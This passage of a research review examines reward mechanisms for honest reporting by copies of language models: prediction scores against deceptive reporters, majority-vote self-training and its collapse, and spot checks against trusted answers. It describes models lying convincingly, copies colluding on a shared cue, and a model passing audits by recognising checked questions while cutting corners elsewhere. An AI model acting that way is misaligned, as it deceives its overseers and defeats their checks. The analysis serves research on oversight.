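Both theorems protect only against reporters who deviate alone, and Qiu and colleagues state that collusion needs further research. Their slides note that the source, the target and the expert could all collude. The slides suggest using a large and varied group, but describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

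### Recovering accuracy after deceptive training

The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, all reworded to need a free-form answer. The reporters were four instances of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as each reporter.

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model favour the better answer in each pair. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Choosing the pairs by having a language model grade the answers worked less well, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters.

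Two features of the experiment made the task easier than it might be elsewhere. Three of the four reporters were honest, so the pairs contained many good answers. The answers were also scored before this training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones the expert overrates. Qiu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the score withstands optimisation, but it would be a much harder test to train a model that keeps generating answers and receiving scores.

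### Why a weaker expert can do better

In tests with honest and deceptive instances of the same model, prediction scores generally separated the two more clearly when the expert was smaller. Judges generally did worse when they were smaller, and they fell below chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The prediction score still worked when the reporters were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

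Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer, and so predict what Ben will say, without much help from Ann, but a weak juror has to rely on her. With a weak juror, an honest answer from Ann improves the prediction a lot and a lie makes it much worse, so the gap between honest and deceptive scores widens.

There may be another reason. By Bayes' rule, Ann's answer raises the log probability of Ben's by exactly as much as Ben's raises the log probability of Ann's. So with only two reporters, an expert with fully consistent probabilities would give both the same score, even if one was lying. Any difference has to come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, and a stronger expert may have fewer of them. This also casts doubt on the paper's claim that a well-informed reporter helps the expert predict a poorly informed one,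 but not the other way round.

The scores depend on more than the expert's size. In one test, two instances of Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, one honestly and one deceptively. The honest one scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, and 74% when the expert was Qwen2.5-7B itself. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

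Expert size also affects how well the score tracks correctness. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Prediction score | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
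| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Even the best correlation is weak, partly because correctness has only two values. Training can still benefit from a weak signal by averaging it over many pairs.

The relationship between score and accuracy is stronger when scores are averaged by subject. Qiu and colleagues scored Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter expert, and the larger models mostly scored higher. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A principal who used the score to compare models on general knowledge would tend to pick the less accurate one.

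### When the liars are not a minority

Most of these reporters were clones, meaning instances of one model that differed only in their instructions. Honest clones write similar answers, so the score might reward only resemblance to the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of liars among four instances of Llama-3.1-8B.

With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single liar scored below the honest reporters. When two or three of the four lied, the liars scored higher.

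This is what a consistent expert would produce if the liars' answers were more closely related to one another than the honest answers were. Let *H* be the average score for a pair of honest reporters, *D* for a pair of liars and *X* for a mixed pair. Each reporter's total is then:

| Liars among the four | Honest reporter | Liar | Honesty scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*H* + *X* | 3*X* | *H* > *X* |
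| 2 | *H* + 2*X* | *D* + 2*X* | *H* > *D* |
| 3 | 3*X* | 2*D* + *X* | *X* > *D* |

The Mistral results fit *D* > *H* > *X*. If that explanation is right, four liars would have scored higher than four honest reporters. This is the comparison that matters for copies that change their rule together, but the experiment had no group in which all four lied.

Results were better with a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M. Honest reporters scored higher when the group had one or two liars, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each reporter would have scored by switching between honesty and lying while the others kept their answers. On average, reporters scored higher by being honest, however many of the others lied. This is encouraging for reporters who choose alone, but the calculation doesn't measure what a group would gain by switching together.

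Like copies that have learned a common rule, the liars share weights and instructions. But their instructions ask for false, convincing answers and don't mention matching. A free-form question has many wrong answers, so two liars may choose different ones. Training on the score would favour lies that are easier to predict from other copies' answers, so copies that learned to lie this way would probably score higher than the liars in the experiment. They might also learn a rule unrelated to lying, such as following a cue. A weak expert could make that problem worse, because it is less able to predict the cue from the question.

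### Unlike reporters and a model that learned to mislead

Qiu and colleagues also tested a group of six reporters, with one honest and one deceptive instance each of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Weaker experts were again better at separating honest from deceptive answers. Resemblance to an honest majority can't explain this result, because half the reporters were deceptive. The style of a single model can't explain it either, because the reporters came from three model families. But the deceptive instances still shared instructions, and honest answers from different families may agree because the models share errors as well as knowledge.

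Another test used MisleadLM, which other researchers had trained on human feedback in the usual way and which had learned to mislead people as a result. Its honest counterpart was Llama-2-7B, the model it was built from. The pattern was the same, so the method doesn't depend on the deceptive model having been told to lie. However, MisleadLM learned to mislead human readers, whereas training on the prediction score would push a model to mislead the expert.

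### Rewards for plain agreement

In a simpler approach that needs no expert, the principal samples many answers to a question from one model, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. It samples 64 answers to each question to find the most common one.

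This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. On several benchmarks, the trained model's answers were more accurate on average than a majority vote of the original model's answers.

This is partly because wrong answers to these problems vary. Early in training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the most common answer is wrong, other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly earn nothing. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. In the main tests, gains were also much smaller on graduate-level science questions with four options, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on them.

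*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives another reason why wrong majorities can do little harm. Each training step combines many questions, and errors that point in different directions largely cancel. The researchers reversed about 20% of correct rewards and measured how closely the resulting update matched training on the true answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they reversed rewards at random, the figure stayed at about 1. When they chose the rewards by answer length, it fell to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made it negative. Errors that follow a shared rule are far more damaging than the same number of unrelated errors.

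The majority's errors were largely unrelated in the models tested, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Even so, training on true answers raised accuracy more than training on majority rewards. Majority votes on a set of 500 mathematics problems were right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 steps, they were right 84.5% of the time with true answers and 77.2% with majority rewards.

Longer training can destroy the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first improved a model about as fast as rewarding correct answers. On the largest of their three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then, the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

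The prediction score should discourage this kind of collapse. An expert that has seen three identical answers from Ben can predict the fourth without Ann's help, so Ann earns almost nothing. But a wrong answer that is specific to one question can earn a reward under both methods.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how majority rewards entrench such answers. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers match the majority, and training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its previous version. The best the model can do in one round is to raise the share to

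*p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

When β is 1, a majority answer with a 60% share rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Actual training moves the share only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right.

In their experiments, five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself all produced early gains followed by decline. Adjusting the settings mostly changed when the decline came. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, so the method is safer for adapting a model to a particular test than for prolonged training.

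Other studies found similar problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, majority rewards produced lasting gains only in models that had already received extra training in mathematics. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority rewards with true answers for training on AIME problems. Agreement rose much faster under majority rewards, but this didn't improve accuracy.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority answer from 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority from a larger sample is wrong even more often. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this fixed error from the chance error of a small sample. Their training method limits the harm from chance errors and matched or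 beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. They left the fixed error alone because a principal generally can't identify it without outside information.

Some methods look for warning signs in the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from a model's samples. The survey notes that such safeguards reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds evidence from outside the model by checking answers with a tool. In its example, a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round under majority rewards, and the tool check can correct it.

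## Checking a small share of reports against trusted answers

A principal can often get trusted reports on a few questions, for example by paying an expert to compare some of the summaries with their documents. These reports help the principal tell whether copies agree because they report the truth or because they share something else. Copies that say yes whenever a summary has an even number of letters always match one another, but they match the expert only half the time. Copies that swap yes and no match the expert even less often. The check still works if the expert makes mistakes, as long as the expert's answers are related to the truth and unrelated to the cue the copies use, such as the number of letters.

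Payments based on reports alone can't guarantee that reporting honestly pays more than reporting a shared cue, so Gao and colleagues use spot checking. The principal checks each report with a fixed probability and pays a checked reporter for agreeing with the trusted answer. They compare two ways to pay for unchecked reports, a peer score and a flat amount that is the same for everyone.

### How often to check

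Take the design with the flat payment, *W*. Let *p* be the checking rate, *c* the cost of the effort, *Y* the average checked score for reporting the wanted signal, and *Z* the best average checked score that a reporter can get without effort. An honest reporter expects *pY* + (1 − *p*)*W* − *c*, and one who skips the work expects *pZ* + (1 − *p*)*W*. The flat payment cancels, so honesty pays more if

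*p* > *c* / (*Y* − *Z*).

Suppose the principal scores checked reports as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, with the expert as the peer. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the reporter 80%, their answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on the same summary and 0.50 on different summaries. An honest reporter therefore earns the difference, 0.24, on average per checked report, while one who relies on a useless cue earns 0. If the effort of reading is equivalent to 0.06, the principal has to check 0.06/0.24, or 25%, of the reports.

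The rate rises quickly if the cheap signal says something about the truth:

| Accuracy of the cheap signal | Its checked score | Gain from reading | Least checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 37.5% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.04 | none is enough |

The principal can check fewer reports by paying more for those it checks. If checked scores were worth ten times as much, checking 2.5% of reports would be enough in the first row. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) compares this to public transport, where rare ticket inspections need large fines. The drawback is that payments become noisier. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each checked score by the checking rate. This keeps the average incentive the same at any rate, but the variance of the payments grows in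 inverse proportion to the rate.

If every unchecked report earns the same flat payment, no reporter's payment depends on anyone else's report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and no shared rule or coalition can do better. If training doesn't penalize copies for effort, *c* is zero and any positive checking rate is enough on average.

### Why adding peer scores can require more checking

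Gao and colleagues prove that peer scores often don't reduce the number of checks needed, even though they use information that the flat payment ignores. Consider the effortless answering rule that does best when checked. Suppose that, with no checks and no effort cost, everyone using this rule is an equilibrium that pays each reporter at least as much as honesty. Then making honesty the best-paid equilibrium with peer scores takes at least as much checking as making it dominant without them.

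The reason is that a flat payment is neutral between honesty and the cue, while a peer score can favour the cue. The checks then have to outweigh that advantage as well as the cost of effort. In the summary example, copies that follow the even-letter rule earn 0.50 on unchecked reports under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, and honest ones with independent errors earn 0.18. Honesty pays more only if

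0.24*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.06 > 0.50(1 − *p*),

which requires checking 68% of the reports instead of 25%. Even if reading were free, the rate would be 57%.

Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for detail-free mechanisms from a dozen papers, assuming all reporters see the same evenly split cue.

A classroom scheme shows the same effect. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015), students lose marks for differing from the instructor's grade if there is one, and otherwise from the average of the other students' grades. Suppose the instructor grades a fraction *p* of the work, and the other students all give grades one point too high. A student who reads the work does best by moving only a fraction *p* of the way from the inflated grade towards the true one, because the other students' grades still count. Compared with giving the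 inflated grade, this reduces the expected loss by *p*² times the penalty for a one-point error. With checks alone, an honest grade would reduce the expected loss by *p* times that penalty. In the paper's example, the effort of reading is equivalent to a quarter of the penalty, so the instructor has to check half of the work. By the same calculation, checking 25% would be enough if students were penalized only through checks.

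### When peer scores still help

The theorem compares guarantees about the best-paid equilibrium. If reporters already answer honestly, the principal may only need to keep them honest, and peer scores can help a lot with that. At a checking rate of 10%, checks alone give a reporter an expected gain of 0.024 from reading, less than the 0.06 that reading costs. If unchecked reports earn a peer score and the peers are honest, the gain is 0.186. The gain still covers the cost if the peers follow the even-letter rule on up to about 21% of summaries.

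*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the general claim that peer prediction makes things worse. It rates a peer score by the share of tasks a principal would have to check to get the same effort for the same money. It cites earlier work in which peer scores were competitive with checking 20% of tasks, if reporters were already working fairly hard. But it assumes that reporters always report what they see and choose only how hard to look, which leaves out shared cues. The two results don't conflict, because they assume different behaviour by reporters.

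De Alfaro and colleagues keep the peer component for a similar reason, arguing that it amplifies the instructor's incentive. Under their formula, this is true of a class that grades honestly but not of one that has settled on inflated grades. In one class of 83 students, the share who gave top marks to everything they graded had reached 60% by the thirteenth assignment. Across many classes, this share was 24.3% before instructor checks were introduced and 11.3% on assignments that used them. Their conclusion that unjustified top grades effectively ceased seems too strong, since only 73% of students' top marks went to work that instructors also graded within 10% of the top grade, and instructors chose whether to use the checks.

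Their theorem also excludes strategies such as hashing the text of a submission. They argue that students would never agree to a scheme that gave some of them bad grades at random, but this argument doesn't apply to copies of a model grading someone else's work.

Experiments haven't settled whether combining rewards helps. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a forecasting trial in which one group's rewards combined a proper scoring rule with correlated agreement, but every group forecast worse than random guessing.

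### Spreading a few checks through a crowd

With a fixed checking rate, the principal's work grows in proportion to the number of reporters. Chains of trust avoid this by letting checked reporters stand in for the expert.

De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, arrange workers in a tree with the supervisor at the top. Each worker does *k* tasks, one of which the worker directly above has also done, and pays a penalty if their answers to it differ. The worker doesn't know which task it is. To keep everyone's error rate below ε, the penalty has to be at least

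*k* × (effort saved per unit of extra error, at ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The last factor allows for mistakes by the worker above. If ε is 20%, the penalty has to be 1.67 times as large as it would be with a perfect checker. This factor is the same at every level, so the incentive doesn't weaken further down the tree. The top workers are honest because of the supervisor, the next level because the top workers are honest, and so on.

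Workers have to know their level. If they don't, everyone giving the same constant answer can be an equilibrium in any crowd larger than 2*k*, because a worker is more likely to face another defector than the supervisor.

Copies cause a further problem. In a tree where the supervisor and each worker check five others, four levels hold 780 workers. If all of them follow the even-letter rule, only the top five risk a penalty, whereas honest workers with independent errors would disagree with the worker above them 32% of the time. Following the rule isn't an equilibrium, because the top five would do better by reading. But that argument assumes each level changes its rule separately, and copies that ignore their level all change together.

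Goel and Faltings estimate each worker's accuracy instead:

1. A few workers answer some questions with known answers, mixed with new ones. The principal estimates how often each worker is right.
2. Other workers answer some of the same new questions. The principal works out their accuracy from how often they agree with the first group.
3. Their answers to further questions serve to evaluate the next group.

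In the summary example, suppose Cal's checked accuracy is 80% and Ann agrees with Cal on 68% of the summaries. Ann's accuracy *a* satisfies 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.68, so it is 80%. Her reward is the sum of her accuracies on true yeses and true noes, minus one, which is 0.6. If she swaps her answers, she earns −0.6, and if she always says yes, she earns zero. Cal doesn't have to be honest, because if he swapped his answers, the principal would find that his accuracy was 20% and still calculate Ann's correctly. Honesty is therefore dominant for Ann as long as Cal's answers carry some information. The principal leaves a worker out of the chain if their answers carry none. In a simulation, giving five workers 30 tasks with known answers was enough to reward 780 workers.

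However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent given the truth. At the correlation of 0.68 that Liu measured between repeated answers from one model, Ann and Cal would agree on about 90% of the summaries, and the calculation would put Ann's accuracy at an impossible 116%. Copies could also exploit this assumption. If each copy follows the even-letter rule on a random half of the summaries, its true accuracy falls to 65%. But two such copies agree 67% of the time, so the formula puts the second copy's accuracy at 107% and pays it 1.13, nearly twice what an honest reporter with independent errors earns.

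### Choosing what to check

Companies that buy labels often mix questions with known answers into the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays annotators a bonus for passing a test made up of these questions. If annotators worked at a fixed level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would fall exponentially with the number of test questions, *n*. But annotators who expect to pass comfortably can reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, and the variance then falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).

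Liu and colleagues recommend test questions whose answers are certain and that look like the other questions. In their experiment with 90 annotators, passing these questions predicted accuracy on the rest of the work better than passing obvious checks that told people which option to select. Obvious checks are even less useful for models. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two language models passed an attention check that only 24% of crowd workers passed.

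The principal should usually choose which reports to check without looking at them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that had to report which factors influenced an answer. When the chance of a check depended on the report, a simulated rational reporter left out factors that mattered. Setting a minimum checking rate for all reports, regardless of their content, restored honesty. Five language models moved in the same direction as the simulated reporter, most clearly the two strongest.

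An exception is when the principal knows which way reporters want to lie. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers people who report their own scores and always want higher ones. Its best scheme gives everyone at least a minimum grade and checks higher claims more often. If the minimum is 0.5 and a caught liar gets zero, the principal checks a claim of 0.8 with probability 0.375. Someone who falsely claims 0.8 then expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the guaranteed minimum.

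### What one check reveals about every copy

Copies of a model share an answering rule, so every check is evidence about all of them, whereas human reporters differ and checking one gives little evidence about the next. An honest copy matches the expert 74% of the time, and a copy that follows the even-letter rule matches 50% of the time. About 40 checks are enough to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way, whether the copies answer a thousand questions or a million. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same principle to audit companies that run models for customers. The number of audits depends on the share of dishonest answers and the desired confidence, not on the total volume. The principal therefore has much less need for a chain of trust when the reporters are copies.

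When unchecked questions earn a flat payment, every answer to them gets the same reward in training, so only the checked questions change the model. Using checks alone is therefore ordinary training on a small set of trusted answers, and the principal relies on the model to behave the same way on unchecked questions.

A model that can tell which questions the principal checks could read carefully on those, follow a cue on the rest, and pass every check. Recognising only some of the checks also weakens the incentive to read. If the principal checks 25% of the summaries and the model recognises half of those, each remaining summary has only a 14% chance of being checked, too low to make reading worthwhile in the example above. The principal would have to check 40% of the summaries to bring that chance back to 25%.

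Goel and Faltings note that known answers leak when a principal reuses them, and de Alfaro and colleagues add that workers can find the test questions by comparing their assignments. A model may also have seen the questions in training. The principal can remove these clues by drawing the sample at random after the reports are in and only then asking the expert. But the sample has to include every kind of question. If experts can judge only short documents, a model can learn to be careful only with short documents. Liu and colleagues' preference for questions whose answers are certain carries a similar risk, because a model may notice that a question is unusually easy.

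The other danger is that the trusted source is a related model. Liu and colleagues select their test questions with a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences, though they suggest having human experts filter the selection. If a related model also supplies the answers, it may miss the same invented figure as the copies, and a copy that reports the figure then loses money.

A copy that follows a shared cue can then outscore an honest one even when the principal checks every report. Suppose the trusted model repeats the user's opinion on 40% of the summaries and is otherwise right 90% of the time, and the opinions are evenly split and unrelated to the truth. An honest copy's checked score falls from 0.24 to 0.14, while a copy that always repeats the user's opinion scores 0.20 without reading the summaries. Checking more reports would strengthen the incentive to agree with the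 user.
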